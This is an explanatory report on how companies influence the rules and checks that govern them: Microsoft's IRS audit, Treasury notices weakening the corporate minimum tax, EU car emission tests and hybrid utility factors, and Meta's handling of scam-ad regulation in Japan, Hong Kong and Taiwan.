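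Access to Appeals was worth a lot to Microsoft. According to a 2016 report by the inspector general who oversees the IRS, appeals in transfer pricing cases cut the tax owed by 81% on average. Willie Chin, a retired appeals officer, told Kiel that officers often feel pressure to be lenient. But a deep cut can also be reasonable, because officers are supposed to allow for the chance that the IRS would lose in court. If they think it has a 30% chance of winning, they might settle for 30 cents on the dollar.

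Microsoft fought the summons in court and lost. The judge wrote that the hiring of Quinn Emanuel "troubled" him, but he found it lawful. By then the company had also turned to Congress. In May 2015 Senator Orrin Hatch, who chaired the committee that oversees the IRS and had Microsoft among his top campaign contributors, asked the agency to stop using the firm immediately. That autumn Microsoft, the US Chamber of Commerce and other business groups formed the Coalition for Effective and Efficient Tax Administration. Its lobbyists asked lawmakers to limit three powers the team had used, by making it harder to bypass Appeals, restricting the designated summons and forbidding outside lawyers to question witnesses.

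Coalition members told Congress that the tactics threatened small businesses, but they had hardly any examples. Between 2010 and 2019 the IRS blocked an appeal in 13 cases, issued a designated summons to one company besides Microsoft, and hired outside lawyers for an audit once. It completed about 18,000 audits of corporations with more than $1 billion in assets between 2010 and 2018. The coalition's spokesman replied that changes in audit practice often spread from one part of the IRS to another.

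The Taxpayer First Act became law in July 2019 with the support of large majorities in both parties. It included milder versions of the coalition's proposals, among many other reforms of the IRS. The agency may no longer let outside lawyers question a witness under oath. It can still bypass Appeals and issue a designated summons, but must follow a new procedure and report to Congress when it does.

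There is a reasonable case for the first of these limits. Questioning people under oath about their taxes is a government power, and Quinn Emanuel also represented Microsoft's competitors Google and Motorola. A legislator might have voted for this limit without any lobbying. The other two are harder to explain this way, because the IRS had rarely used the powers they restricted and there was little abuse to correct.

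Microsoft still faced the audit after the law changed. In January 2020 the same judge ordered the company to hand over nearly all the remaining disputed documents, writing that avoiding or evading tax was a significant purpose of the transactions, "if not the sole purpose". Any benefit to Microsoft from the change in the law would come in future audits, and other large companies would share it.

Kiel argues that the campaign also made the IRS more timid. In 2016, when time was running out on an audit of Facebook, the agency considered a designated summons but did not issue one, although the auditors had not finished gathering facts. The law was three years away, so any effect the campaign had here came from the threat of a law. The number of large audits that ended in disagreement fell from 185 to 25 over the years Kiel examined. However, the IRS had lost more than a third of its enforcement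 staff since 2010, and an agency with too few auditors will dispute fewer cases regardless of the law. These figures therefore do not show how much the lobbying contributed.

In October 2023, Microsoft disclosed that the IRS wanted another $28.9 billion in tax for 2004 to 2013, plus penalties and interest. Microsoft answered that it had followed the rules and paid what it owed. It said the dispute was about how to divide profits between countries, and that many multinationals share costs with their subsidiaries in the same way. It also said the IRS had not counted tax Microsoft had since paid under the 2017 law, and that counting it could lower the bill by up to $10 billion. Microsoft had argued earlier in court that the Puerto Rican company was a real business with real risks.

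Microsoft took the case to the Office of Appeals, which the IRS had considered bypassing in 2014. If Appeals cut the $28.9 billion by the 81% average, Microsoft would save about $23 billion, but Appeals doesn't have to follow the average. In its annual report for the year to June 2025, twenty years after the deal, Microsoft said it did not expect a final resolution within the next twelve months. It can still go to court if the appeal fails.

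### The corporate minimum tax

Large companies calculate their profits twice, once for shareholders and once for the IRS. The IRS figure is often much lower because tax law allows deductions that accounting rules do not. Under the corporate alternative minimum tax, part of the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, a company with average profits above $1 billion pays either 21% of its taxable income or 15% of the profit it reports to shareholders, with some adjustments, whichever is more. The source for this rule is *Treasury Should Reject Lobbying Efforts to Further Weaken Corporate Minimum Tax*, by the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (CBPP), a think tank that opposes the recent changes to the tax.

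Suppose a company reports a profit of $2 billion to shareholders and $500 million to the IRS. Its ordinary tax is $105 million and the minimum tax is $300 million, so it pays $300 million. If a new adjustment lets it subtract $1 billion from the $2 billion, the minimum falls to $150 million, even though the rate in the statute is still 15%. If it can subtract $1.3 billion, the minimum falls to $105 million and the company owes only its ordinary tax.

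Companies won their first changes while Congress was writing the law. *How the Trump administration is giving even more tax breaks* (The New York Times, 2025) reports that Democrats added deductions for heavy machinery and for the wireless spectrum that phone companies use, among other exceptions, after industry lobbyists objected to the original proposal. Congressional estimates of the tax's ten-year revenue fell from $319 billion to $222 billion.

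The Treasury and the IRS then had to write the detailed rules. They proposed a long set in 2024, and companies complained that nobody could apply them. *Who Won Gold with the Latest CAMT Guidance from Treasury?* (2026), written by four KPMG advisers for Bloomberg Government, argues that the new tax mixes accounting profit and taxable income, which serve different purposes, and often uses information that appears in neither a company's accounts nor its tax return. For example, a company that replaces a roof may deduct the whole cost at once for tax but spread it over many years in its accounts. Under the 2024 draft, it had to go through the depreciation in its accounts and separate the part that came from repairs. KPMG advises companies that pay the tax, so its staff are not neutral, but the complaint is specific enough for anyone to check against the draft.

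Since June 2025 the Treasury and the IRS have issued five notices, which companies may rely on until final rules exist.

| Notice | Some of what it changed |
| --- | --- |
| 2025-27, June 2025 | A simplified test for which companies are exempt |
| 2025-28, summer 2025 | How companies count income from partnerships |
| 2025-46, September 2025 | Mergers and reorganisations, and companies in financial trouble |
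| 2025-49, September 2025 | Gains on assets a company has not sold, and some goodwill from past acquisitions |
| 2026-7, February 2026 | Research costs from 2022–2024, repairs in every industry, and more kinds of acquired assets |

The first notice mostly saved companies paperwork. Working out whether a company's profits exceed $1 billion under the statute takes a long calculation, and the Treasury had let companies skip it if a simpler one gave less than $500 million. The notice raised this figure to $800 million. A company at $700 million previously had to do the full calculation, which would usually have shown that it was exempt, but can now stop after the simple one. The government loses tax only when a company's profits are much smaller under the simple method than under the full one.

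Later notices were worth more to companies. Strategy, a company that holds a great deal of cryptocurrency, had disclosed that it might owe billions under the minimum tax, because accounting rules count a rise in the value of its holdings as profit even if it sells nothing. Strategy and the crypto exchange Coinbase sought a change, and the lawyers who pressed for it included a former IRS chief counsel and a former secretary of labor, both from the first Trump administration, and a former tax counsel from the Biden administration. On September 30, 2025, the IRS exempted such gains, as the two companies had asked, and within hours Strategy announced that it no longer expected to owe the tax. There is a case for the exemption, since ordinary income tax generally isn't due until the owner sells, and a paper gain can vanish by the following year.

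The Times reports that the private equity firm Blackstone had been asking for changes since early 2023 and got much of what it wanted in the summer of 2025. Cheniere Energy, a gas exporter, disclosed that one notice entitled it to a refund of $380 million. None of these companies has published what it spent persuading the Treasury, so nobody can calculate the return on that spending the way Alexander and colleagues did for the 2004 tax holiday. But three lawyers' fees would be a tiny fraction of a tax bill in the billions.

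The difficulty of the 2024 draft explains some of the notices' changes, such as the higher threshold. It does much less to explain the partnership notice, even though the official title describes that notice as simplifying the tax. According to the Senate Finance Committee's *Fact Sheet on Corporate Alternative Minimum Tax CRA Resolution*, which comes from the notice's opponents, a company can now choose among six ways of counting its income from a partnership, and can choose differently for each one it owns. A company that wants to pay as little as possible will calculate all six. The KPMG advisers, who welcome the February 2026 notice, say it may increase the time and money that companies spend on compliance, because it adds options and most of them require extra statements. If the Treasury had only wanted to make the tax easier to apply, it could have picked one simple method for everybody.

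### Can the Treasury change a tax by notice?

The main legal objection concerns research costs. A 2017 law required companies to spread their research deductions over several years, starting in 2022. A July 2025 law reversed this for domestic research and let companies take their leftover 2022–2024 deductions immediately. These deductions lowered taxable income but not the profit reported to shareholders, so some companies' tax fell below the minimum. Meta said the minimum tax would reduce its expected benefit from the 2025 law by $16 billion (Hanauer 2026, *Trump Administration Provides Biggest Illegal Tax Cuts Yet for Billion-Dollar Corporations*). The February 2026 notice lets companies also subtract the leftover deductions when they calculate the minimum tax.

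Companies had argued that Congress wanted them to have the deductions, and that a minimum tax that took away the benefit would defeat that purpose. CBPP replies that the same 2025 law exempted certain fossil fuel costs from the minimum tax but not these research costs, so Congress knew how to make an exemption and chose not to. Companies also said that relief would encourage innovation, but the research in question was already finished. CBPP's case is stronger on both points, at least on the text of the law. The Treasury responds that the statute gives it broad authority to write rules for the tax, and the dispute is over whether that authority extends to new deductions.

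The notices have critics beyond the left, including Kyle Pomerleau, a tax economist at the right-leaning American Enterprise Institute, who told the Times that the Treasury "has clearly been enacting unlegislated tax cuts". A Treasury spokesperson called the changes practical and said they replaced a "compliance maze" left by the Biden administration, but did not address whether the department had exceeded its powers.

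Courts are unlikely to decide the question, because American courts rarely let people sue over someone else's tax cut, and the companies that receive the cut have no reason to sue.

Opponents therefore turned to Congress, where a simple majority in each chamber can vote under the Congressional Review Act to cancel an agency's rule, subject to the president's veto. Senator Ron Wyden introduced a resolution to cancel the partnership notice, which Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation estimated would cost $10.3 billion. In the Congressional Record, Senator Mike Crapo defended the notice as simplified guidance. The Senate rejected the resolution by 47 votes to 51 on February 10, 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Rejects Push to Nullify Corporate AMT Guidance* (2026). The research notice came out about a week later. In its *Legislative Roundup*, the accounting firm BDO took the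 vote as further evidence that Republicans in Congress would give cover to aggressive rule changes by the Treasury and the IRS.

It is unclear how much of the original $222 billion the tax will now raise. The Times expects "a fraction", and a former IRS official it quotes says the Treasury is "effectively repealing the statute". The one official estimate in the debate, $10.3 billion for the partnership notice, is less than 5% of the original total. The research notice probably costs more, since Meta alone had $16 billion at stake, but some of that may be a matter of timing, because companies that pay the minimum tax receive credits they may be able to use against later tax bills. The Treasury does not have to publish what its rule changes cost, whereas a tax cut in Congress comes with a cost estimate, and legislators may have to offset that cost elsewhere.

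Companies have not tried very hard to get the tax repealed since the notices began. Bloomberg Government's *Companies Press Treasury to Ease Book-Income Tax More in 2026* (2025) reported that business advocates doubted they could get rid of it and were concentrating on further changes to the rules. In August 2026 the American Institute of CPAs, the accountants' professional body, asked for revisions to three of the notices (Cohn, *AICPA wants changes in corporate AMT rules*, 2026). At the end of September, when the guidance was still interim, it was asking for changes to the treatment of companies in financial trouble (O'Bannon, *AICPA Requests Modifications to Interim CAMT Guidance Application for Financially Troubled Companies*, 2026). The Treasury has said it will propose new regulations similar to the notices before it makes any final. Until it does, companies can generally rely on the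 February notice, and they can apparently apply most of it to their 2023 and 2024 returns and claim refunds.

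## How have carmakers and other polluters changed emission limits and tests?

In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accused Volkswagen of breaking American emission standards, and Volkswagen admitted that it had fitted a "defeat device" to diesel cars around the world. The device detected when a car was being tested in a laboratory and turned on its emission controls only then. On the road, with the controls off, the car emitted more nitrogen oxides than the law allowed (Bobek, 2021, *Opinion of Advocate General Bobek delivered on 10 June 2021*).

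Volkswagen secretly broke the emission rules without changing them. When it was caught, it could not argue that its cars had complied, because the standard was the same as before.

Carmakers have also openly got emission rules changed. In Europe, they focused mostly on changing the tests rather than the limits.

### How the EU adopted its road test

The EU's Euro 6 standard allows a diesel car to emit at most 80 milligrams of nitrogen oxides (NOx) per kilometre. For years carmakers had to meet this limit only in a laboratory, on a standard driving cycle. Diesel cars that passed emitted 700 to 800 milligrams per kilometre on real roads, about nine times the limit, according to the European Commission's 2019 Q&A *Clean Mobility*. Cars from several manufacturers besides Volkswagen exceeded the limit.

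EU law requires the Commission, the EU's executive, to revise the test if it no longer reflects emissions on the road. The Commission therefore developed a road test, in which portable equipment on the exhaust measures emissions while the car drives in ordinary traffic.

Only the European Parliament and the Council, where national ministers sit, can change the law that sets the 80-milligram limit. Test procedures can be changed more quickly. The Commission proposes a change, and experts from the national governments can amend it before voting on it in the Technical Committee on Motor Vehicles. The Parliament and the Council can then accept or reject the result.

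The committee approved the method for the road test in May 2015, four months before the Volkswagen scandal. On October 28, it decided how much a car could emit in the test by setting a *conformity factor*, which multiplies the laboratory limit. With a factor of 1, a car would have to stay within 80 milligrams on the road too. The Commission had proposed a factor of 1.6, falling later to 1.2, according to DieselNet's *EU court rejects “excessively high” RDE NOx limits* (2018). The committee settled on 2.1, falling to 1.5.

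| Conformity factor for NOx | Factor | Road limit (mg/km) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First stage, as the Commission proposed it | 1.6 | 128 |
| First stage, as adopted (new models from September 2017) | 2.1 | 168 |
| Second stage, as the Commission proposed it | 1.2 | 96 |
| Second stage, as adopted (new models from January 2020) | 1.5 | 120 |
| Second stage, after a revision in 2018 | 1.43 | 114 |
| New models from September 2023 | 1.10 | 88 |

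Some allowance is reasonable because portable equipment is less accurate than a laboratory, so a car that emits 80 milligrams may show a higher reading. But the Commission's own Joint Research Centre had put this uncertainty as low as a factor of 1.2, according to *EU must withdraw carmakers’ ‘license to pollute’* by the campaign group Transport & Environment (T&E). That factor covers readings of up to 96 milligrams, so it doesn't justify the other 72 milligrams, between 96 and 168.

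The Commission justified the first factor by saying it also had to cover the statistical uncertainty of the test procedure. The same car can do well on one road trip and badly on another. Quell reported for Courthouse News that manufacturers also said measuring emissions on the road was difficult and they needed more time.

T&E says that governments "bowed to lobbying by carmakers", and Quell also attributes the looser limit to industry pressure. The committee's vote fits this account but does not prove it, because governments of countries that build many cars may worry about jobs and exports even without lobbying.

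DieselNet, which covers engine emissions, thinks the critics misunderstood the numbers. Emissions depend heavily on how a car is driven, so a limit means little without its test, and 168 milligrams on the road was much harder to meet than 80 in the old laboratory cycle. A car that emitted 750 milligrams on the road had to cut that by 78% to pass. Carmakers had to improve the catalysts that remove NOx from the exhaust and add them to models that had none.

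The committee's new test was far stricter than having no road test, but much looser than the one the Commission had proposed. The existing rules required carmakers to limit emissions "under normal conditions of use", which gives some support to the view that the 80-milligram limit already applied on the road. If it did, the committee had also more than doubled a legal limit that it had no power to change.

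### Three cities go to court

Paris, Brussels and Madrid, which all had to reduce air pollution, asked the EU's courts to strike down the factors. In December 2018 they won in the General Court, the EU's second-highest court. It held that the factors had in practice changed the 80-milligram limit, an essential part of the law that only the Parliament and the Council could change, by passing legislation.

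The court annulled the factors but not the road test. It kept the factors in force until February 2020 to protect carmakers and buyers who had relied on them. It rejected Paris's claim for one euro in symbolic damages.

The Commission, Germany and Hungary appealed, and the European carmakers' association, ACEA, joined the case on their side. The Commission argued that the limit had never changed, since cars still had to meet it in the laboratory. At the same time, it asked the Parliament and the Council to pass the same factors as ordinary legislation, 2.1 for the first stage and 1.43 after that. This would have met the General Court's objection without making cars any cleaner. According to T&E, carmakers had warned that without the factors they might be unable to sell 7.5 million diesel vehicles they planned to build.

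The appeal was about whether the cities had the right to sue. To challenge an EU regulation like this one, they had to show that it directly affected their legal position. Many cities keep dirtier cars out of certain areas, usually based on the cars' Euro category. If a car that emits 168 milligrams counts as Euro 6, a city that allows Euro 6 cars into an area has to allow that car too, unless the city finds another way to tell clean cars from dirty ones.

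The General Court had gone further and held that EU law forbade cities to exclude Euro 6 cars on environmental grounds. Michal Bobek, an advocate general who advised the EU's highest court on the appeal, disagreed. He thought a city could exclude whatever cars it liked, so the looser factor made the city's work harder but took away none of its powers. On balance, he still thought the cities could sue, because the factor changed how they could use those powers, but he called the question "a close call".

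In January 2022 the Court of Justice dismissed the cities' case as inadmissible, holding that the regulation did not directly concern them. It therefore never ruled on whether the committee had been allowed to set a factor of 2.1. Hungary had argued that the regulation directly concerned only the manufacturers and the national authorities that approve cars. As with the Treasury's tax notices, those who could easily sue had no reason to, because the manufacturers had wanted the looser factor and the authorities belonged to the governments that had voted for it.

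The cities' lawsuit nevertheless seems to have had an effect. In *Euro 6e*, a policy update from the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, Dornoff (2022) attributes the next revision of the factor to the 2018 judgment. The Joint Research Centre studied the portable equipment extensively, and in July 2022, six months after the cities had lost, the national experts lowered the factor to 1.10. The resulting limit of 88 milligrams is stricter than the 96 the Commission had first proposed. The rules already called for a yearly review and the equipment was improving, so the factor might have fallen without the lawsuit, though probably more slowly.

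The same amendment made it easier for independent organisations to test cars already on the road, and required authorities to act on what they found. But it also shortened the list of technical data that manufacturers must publish. Dornoff objects that independent testers need some of the deleted information to choose which cars to test.

### What the road test did to emissions

Diesel cars became much cleaner. The European Commission cites research by its Joint Research Centre in which the latest models approved under the road test emitted 20 to 60 milligrams per kilometre, compared with 700 to 800 before. Their emissions were below 80, although the law allowed 168.

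Carmakers have a reason to keep emissions well below a road-test limit, because results vary with traffic, weather and the driver. A car that averages 160 milligrams would fail many of its tests. A generous factor therefore mainly protects carmakers from failing on an unusually bad test drive, or helps models with weaker emission controls pass.

T&E looked at 307 road tests that manufacturers had published for new diesel cars. In 87% of them, the car stayed below 80 milligrams both in the city and over the whole trip, and 59 cars stayed below 20. Only eight exceeded 80 over the whole trip, but 37 did if the city part is counted separately. Volvo had 11 of these city results, Hyundai-Kia 9 and Ford 6. Most carmakers could evidently build a diesel car that met the original limit on the road, and the factor mostly protected models that could not meet it.

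These figures come from 2019, however, and the committee voted in 2015. Carmakers had asked for time, and they may have needed it to develop the cars that later did so well. The test results also came from the industry and count tests, not cars sold.

The timetable may have mattered more than the factor. New models had to pass the road test from September 2017, but carmakers could keep selling older models without it until September 2019. A first-stage factor of 1.2 would have lowered the road limit by 72 milligrams, but an older model that emitted 750 milligrams exceeded even the looser limit that was adopted by 582. A car sold in 2018 may stay on the road for a decade or more, yet nobody challenged the two-year delay in court.

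Some governments still want the law to say that the limit applies only in the laboratory. In February 2026 comments in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus IX (Automotive)* (2026), the Czech Republic asked for the Euro 6 law to clarify "normal use" and state explicitly that emission limits correspond to the laboratory cycles, not to emissions in real driving. On that reading, a diesel car that emitted 80 milligrams in the laboratory and 750 on the road would have met the limit, unless it contained a forbidden device.

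### How much do plug-in hybrids run on electricity?

A plug-in hybrid has a battery that can be charged from a socket and a petrol or diesel engine for when the battery runs out. The laboratory measures its carbon dioxide (CO₂) emissions once with a charged battery and once with an empty one. The two results are then combined using the *utility factor*, the assumed share of the distance that owners drive on electricity.

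*Good on Paper*, a blogger's analysis (LeRaffl, 2026), gives the example of a hybrid that emits next to nothing on its battery and 160 grams of CO₂ per kilometre on petrol. If the utility factor is 75%, the petrol engine accounts for a quarter of the distance, and the official figure is 0.25 × 160 = 40 grams per kilometre. If the utility factor is 25%, the official figure for the same car and driver is 0.75 × 160 = 120 grams.

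Each carmaker must keep the average official figure for all the new cars it sells below a target, which is 93.6 grams across the EU for 2025 to 2029. A carmaker that misses its target pays €95 per excess gram for each car it registered that year. Suppose a carmaker exactly on target sells a million cars, including 100,000 plug-in hybrids. If a stricter utility factor adds 20 grams to each hybrid's official figure, the average for all its cars rises by 2 grams, and the carmaker owes €190 million a year. It could avoid the fine by selling more electric cars, but it might have to sell them at a loss.

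The EU can check the assumption because new cars have had to carry fuel meters since 2021. According to the European Environment Agency, the latest data cover 9.9 million cars and vans. T&E's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim* uses these data to assess plug-in hybrids registered in 2024. The hybrids emitted 145 grams per kilometre on the road, compared with 24 in the official test. Conventional cars emitted 169 on the road, so the hybrids emitted only 14% less.

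Researchers other than T&E, which campaigns against plug-in hybrids, found much the same in earlier data. Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff (2026), in *On the way to ‘real-world’ CO2 values*, calculated that plug-in hybrids emitted 265% more than their official figure if registered in 2021, and 401% more if registered in 2023. The gap for other cars with engines was 18% to 19%. Owners charge their hybrids less often than the test assumes, and the engine often runs even in electric mode. New Mobility News (2026) reports the ICCT's estimate that plug-in hybrids registered from 2021 to 2025 will emit about 100 million tonnes more CO₂ than the official figures imply, assuming each car drives 240,000 kilometres in its lifetime.

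Official emissions figures for plug-in hybrids fell between 2023 and 2024 while their real emissions rose. Bigger batteries are probably part of the reason. The test uses a car's electric range to set its utility factor, the share of driving assumed to be electric, so a longer range lowers the official figure whether or not the owner ever plugs the car in.

In 2022 the EU decided to correct the utility factor in two steps. Increasing the reference distance in the formula lowers the assumed share of electric driving for any given range. Dornoff calculated how the two steps would affect a BMW X1 with an electric range of about 70 kilometres. The Öko-Institut, a German research institute, estimated how far the average hybrid's real fuel consumption would exceed the official figure under each version.

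| Version of the formula | Reference distance | Official CO₂ of the BMW X1 | Excess of real over official consumption |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Until 2024 | 800 km | 45 g/km | more than 300% |
| First correction, from 2025 | 2,200 km | 96 g/km | about 100% |
| Second correction, planned for 2027 | 4,260 km | 122 g/km | about 40% |

The first correction matched the average use of privately owned hybrids, and the second would also have accounted for company cars. The German research project Ariadne found that the 2025 formula was still too optimistic and that the second correction was about the right size.

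### The campaign to stop the second correction

By September 2025, lobby groups for carmakers and their suppliers had asked the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, to drop the changes, according to T&E's *Car industry paves way for new emissions scandal ten years after Dieselgate* (Damiani). The VDA, the German carmakers' association, openly called for suspending the second correction. It said that most owners drive their hybrids mainly on electricity, and that industry and policymakers should instead find ways to raise the share of electric driving. The claim that most owners drive mainly on electricity is inconsistent with fuel-meter readings, at least for the average car.

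Governments and legislators supported the request. In the same comments from February 2026, the Czech Republic urged the EU to keep the current factor, arguing that plug-in hybrids would otherwise no longer count as low-emission vehicles and manufacturers would stop investing in them. By June, a preliminary draft in the European Parliament proposed suspending further corrections. The Commission said that month that it would still make the second correction on November 29, 2026.

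On November 28, a day before the deadline, the Commission proposed to postpone the correction until January 2030 for hybrids with an electric range of at least 80 kilometres. In a statement quoted in Tuoi Tre News' *EU set to delay plug-in hybrid emissions rating update until 2030* (2026), it said that this would give manufacturers "temporary short-term flexibility" to improve their hybrids, and an incentive to build cars with longer ranges. The freeze would apply retroactively from November 29. According to Business Quarter's *EU proposes delay to hybrid emissions changes* (2026), the proposal went to the Technical Committee on Motor Vehicles, which had raised the conformity factor from 1.6 to 2.1 eleven years earlier. The committee is due to vote on December 8, 2026, according to LeRaffl, and the Parliament and the member states can still object.

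Carmakers did not get everything they asked for. Hybrids with shorter ranges lose the more generous formula, and the Commission says it will update the factor regularly from 2030, using data from the road. The freeze would also preserve a smaller gap between real and official emissions than the sixfold one, which comes from cars registered in 2024, before the first correction. Going by the Öko-Institut's estimate, the average hybrid would use about twice as much fuel under the frozen formula as its official figure implies.

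The industry's one fair complaint is that carmakers cannot make people charge their cars, and that a company whose customers charge every night gains nothing by it, because every hybrid with the same range gets the same utility factor. This is a reason to base each carmaker's factor on its own cars' meter readings, but it does not justify a factor that meter readings have shown to be wrong for hybrids as a whole.

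Carmakers' argument that they need more time is also less convincing here than it was with the road test. They had known the schedule since 2022, and the rules had provided for a review against real driving data before the second step. Those data then showed that the gap between official and real emissions was growing. An incentive for longer ranges would help only if owners used them, and so far real emissions have risen while official ones have fallen.

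Raising the conformity factor let cars emit more without changing how emissions were measured, whereas freezing the utility factor keeps the measurement inaccurate. The fleet target stays at 93.6 grams, but a carmaker can meet it with cars that emit far more. Buyers also see inaccurate emissions figures, and governments that tax cars by their official emissions collect less than they intended.

### Exemptions by email

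In March 2025, the EPA set up an email address where American companies could request a presidential exemption from any of nine rules on toxic air pollution. Requests were due by the end of the month. This procedure was much simpler than the one in Europe, where carmakers needed a committee of national governments to agree with them. Under the Clean Air Act, the president may exempt a plant for up to two years at a time if the technology to meet the standard is not available and the exemption is in the interest of national security.

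In April 2025, President Trump exempted nearly 70 coal-fired power plants from a 2024 rule on mercury and other toxic metals. In July he exempted about 100 more facilities, including chemical plants and sites that sterilise medical equipment with ethylene oxide, a gas that causes cancer.

Companies usually have to spend money to find out whether an overseer will change a rule for them, but here the overseer invited them to ask. They also have little opportunity to free-ride on each other's requests, since each company seeks relief only for its own plants. Competitors that had already bought the equipment are worse off, since the exempted plants can delay buying it.

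Environmental groups sued over the exemptions, arguing that the technology was available. For the coal rule, they could cite the EPA's own finding, from when it wrote the rule in 2024, that most coal plants already met the tighter limit on metals. Some of the remaining plants would have had to spend a great deal to comply, but the legal test is whether the technology is available, regardless of cost.

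## How have platforms and their users changed content moderation rules?

Governments oversee social media platforms, and the platforms oversee everyone who posts or advertises on them. For example, Taiwan has fined Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, over scam ads, and Meta itself decides whether a politician's post may stay up.

Meta's dealings with governments over scam ads are unusually well documented because its staff wrote down their aims. In December 2025, Reuters reported on internal documents from Meta's finance, legal, public policy and safety departments, in a story that Carrier Management also published. Reuters chose what to quote, and Meta had complained that the documents in an earlier Reuters story gave "a selective view" of its work against fraud.

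### What would it cost Meta to verify its advertisers?

Buying most ads on Facebook requires only an account, which takes an email address or phone number, a name and a date of birth. A scammer whose account Meta closes can open another. Many regulators therefore want platforms to check every advertiser's identity before running an ad. Google announced in 2020 that it would gradually do this, and said in 2025 that it had verified more than 90% of its advertisers.

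In November 2024, Meta's staff described advertiser verification as "commonly understood to be effective at reducing scam-risks". But they estimated that verifying all advertisers would cost about $2 billion, and that Meta could lose up to 4.8% of its revenue by blocking those who stayed unverified. Meta's revenue in 2024 was $164.5 billion, so 4.8% would be $7.9 billion a year.

Continuing as before looked much cheaper for Meta than changing its practices. The earlier Reuters story, included in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*, reports that Meta expected fines of up to $1 billion over scam ads. Every six months, it earned $3.5 billion from just the scam ads it considered a higher legal risk, such as those impersonating a brand or public figure. The story also reports that Meta's leadership had decided to do more only when regulators were about to act. Meta's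 spokesman, Andy Stone, denied that this was company policy.

This calculation depended on the law staying the same. By one internal estimate, laws making Meta liable for its users' scam losses in Europe and Britain could cost it as much as $9.3 billion. Meta therefore had a strong reason to influence new rules, and its staff wrote a "general global playbook" for slowing mandatory advertiser verification. About a year before a country was likely to regulate, Meta would promise a voluntary scheme and ask for time for it to work. Six months later, it would require verification only from "new and risky" advertisers. If the government then required it from all advertisers, Meta would ask for an extension.

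Staff also estimated that Meta could introduce verification in any country in less than six weeks. If they were right, Meta did not need the extra time to prepare, but it would keep earning money from unverified advertisers in the meantime. Stone disputed that Meta had tried to stall or weaken regulation. He called verification "not a silver bullet" and said it worked best alongside more effective tools.

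Meta also considered verifying everyone before any government required it. According to a November 2024 strategy document, announcing this goal would help Meta "better negotiate with lawmakers" and let it "set our own definitions of verification". Policy staff planned an announcement for early 2025, postponed it, and then cancelled it because Meta's leaders had changed their minds.

### How Meta cleaned up the searches in Japan

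In 2024, fake celebrity endorsements and fraudulent investment offers were spreading on Facebook and Instagram in Japan, and Meta feared that the government would soon make verification compulsory. Meta's staff realised that Japanese regulators were searching the Ad Library, the company's public database of ads, as a "simple test" of how well Meta was dealing with scams.

Staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan most often used to find scam ads. They ran those searches repeatedly and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent from both the library and the platforms. They wrote that the aim was to make such content "not findable" for "regulators, investigators, and journalists". After a few months they found fewer than 100 such ads in a week, and none in the last four days.

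Sandeep Abraham, a former fraud investigator at Meta, called the practice "regulatory theater". Stone said there was nothing misleading about it, because fewer scam ads in the library means fewer on the platform. Deleting the ads does remove them from the platform, but the regulators were using their searches to judge the total number of scam ads. Suppose 10,000 scam ads are running and the regulators' usual searches find 500 of them. If Meta deletes those 500, the same searches will find none, although 95% of the scam ads are still running.

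Meta was managing the evidence here. Japan did not require verification, and if the clean searches persuaded it not to, Meta was also shaping the rule. Meta's staff noted with satisfaction that a prominent legislator had told the local press that fraudulent ads were already decreasing. The responsible ministry declined to comment, and nobody has shown that it was about to impose verification or that the searches changed its mind. Meta was also removing more scam ads in general, so some of the improvement the legislator noticed was probably real.

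Japan still relies on voluntary measures. In August 2026, seven government agencies asked five companies, including Google, Meta and X, to strengthen their identity checks (MLex, *Japan asks Google, Meta, TikTok, others to tighten anti-fraud measures*, 2026). The request was official guidance, not an order. The ministry's regular monitoring of platforms carries no penalties either, according to 日本時事新聞's *なりすまし詐欺広告、総務相「自主的な改善を促す」 大手4社は削除実績の開示が不十分* (2026). In July the ministry had concluded that Google, Meta, TikTok and X did not give adequate figures on how many ads they removed, and in November the minister said he would keep encouraging them to improve voluntarily. The August request is more specific than the earlier ones. It asks the companies to report by March 2027 how many ads they refused over failed identity checks and how quickly they handled removal requests.

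It is unclear from police figures whether the voluntary approach has worked. Japan recorded 9,523 investment scams on social media in 2025, nearly 50% more than in 2024. The monthly number peaked at 1,326 in December 2025 and fell to 483 by September 2026, according to 日本時事新聞's *なりすまし詐欺広告、総務省が大手5社から聞き取り SNS投資詐欺は9月483件まで減少* (2026). The fall came without a verification law, which supports the voluntary approach, but the total for the first nine months of 2026 was still higher than a year earlier. Meta is also only partly responsible for these numbers, since victims in 2025 who first encountered the scam through an ad had most often seen it on YouTube.

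Meta later extended the search tactic to other countries, building keyword lists "meant to mimic what regulators may search for". Because Meta owns the Ad Library, it could also change how the test worked. It made searches show only active ads by default, so that past scams no longer appeared, and it automatically rechecked any ad that came up in a search. These rechecks do remove scam ads, but first from the place where regulators look. Managers proposed abolishing keyword search, but Meta decided against it because it feared the regulators' reaction.

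### A charter in Hong Kong and a fine in Taiwan

When financial regulators in Hong Kong considered stricter measures against scams, Meta's staff helped them write a voluntary "anti-scam charter", which Google also signed. In July 2025, a Meta lobbyist told colleagues that Hong Kong had relaxed rules that would have forced Meta to verify financial advertisers, and that the final text "does not introduce new commitments or require additional product development".

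If the lobbyist's account is accurate, Meta got a criterion that it already met. But lobbyists have a reason to exaggerate their successes when writing to colleagues. The regulators behind the charter told Reuters that they have no authority to require advertiser verification, so they may have given up less than the lobbyist claimed. Google said it joined voluntarily because it thought the charter would benefit customers.

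In 2023, Taiwan passed a law requiring platforms to verify advertisers of financial products. Meta asked for more time and got it, but did too little in the following months to satisfy the government. In 2024, regulators extended the requirement to all advertisers and told Meta they would fine it $180,000 for every unverified scam ad. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed its total profits in Taiwan, and that leaving the market would be cheaper than disobeying. Meta hurried to verify its advertisers before the deadline.

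Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs reports a very large improvement since then, but Meta found a much smaller one in its own tests in the places that required verification.

| Reported fall | Who reported it | What fell | What had changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 96% | The ministry | Investment scam ads | Verification and several other measures, over a year |
| 94% | The ministry | Ads impersonating people | The same |
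| Up to 29% | Meta | Scam ads | Verification, measured immediately |

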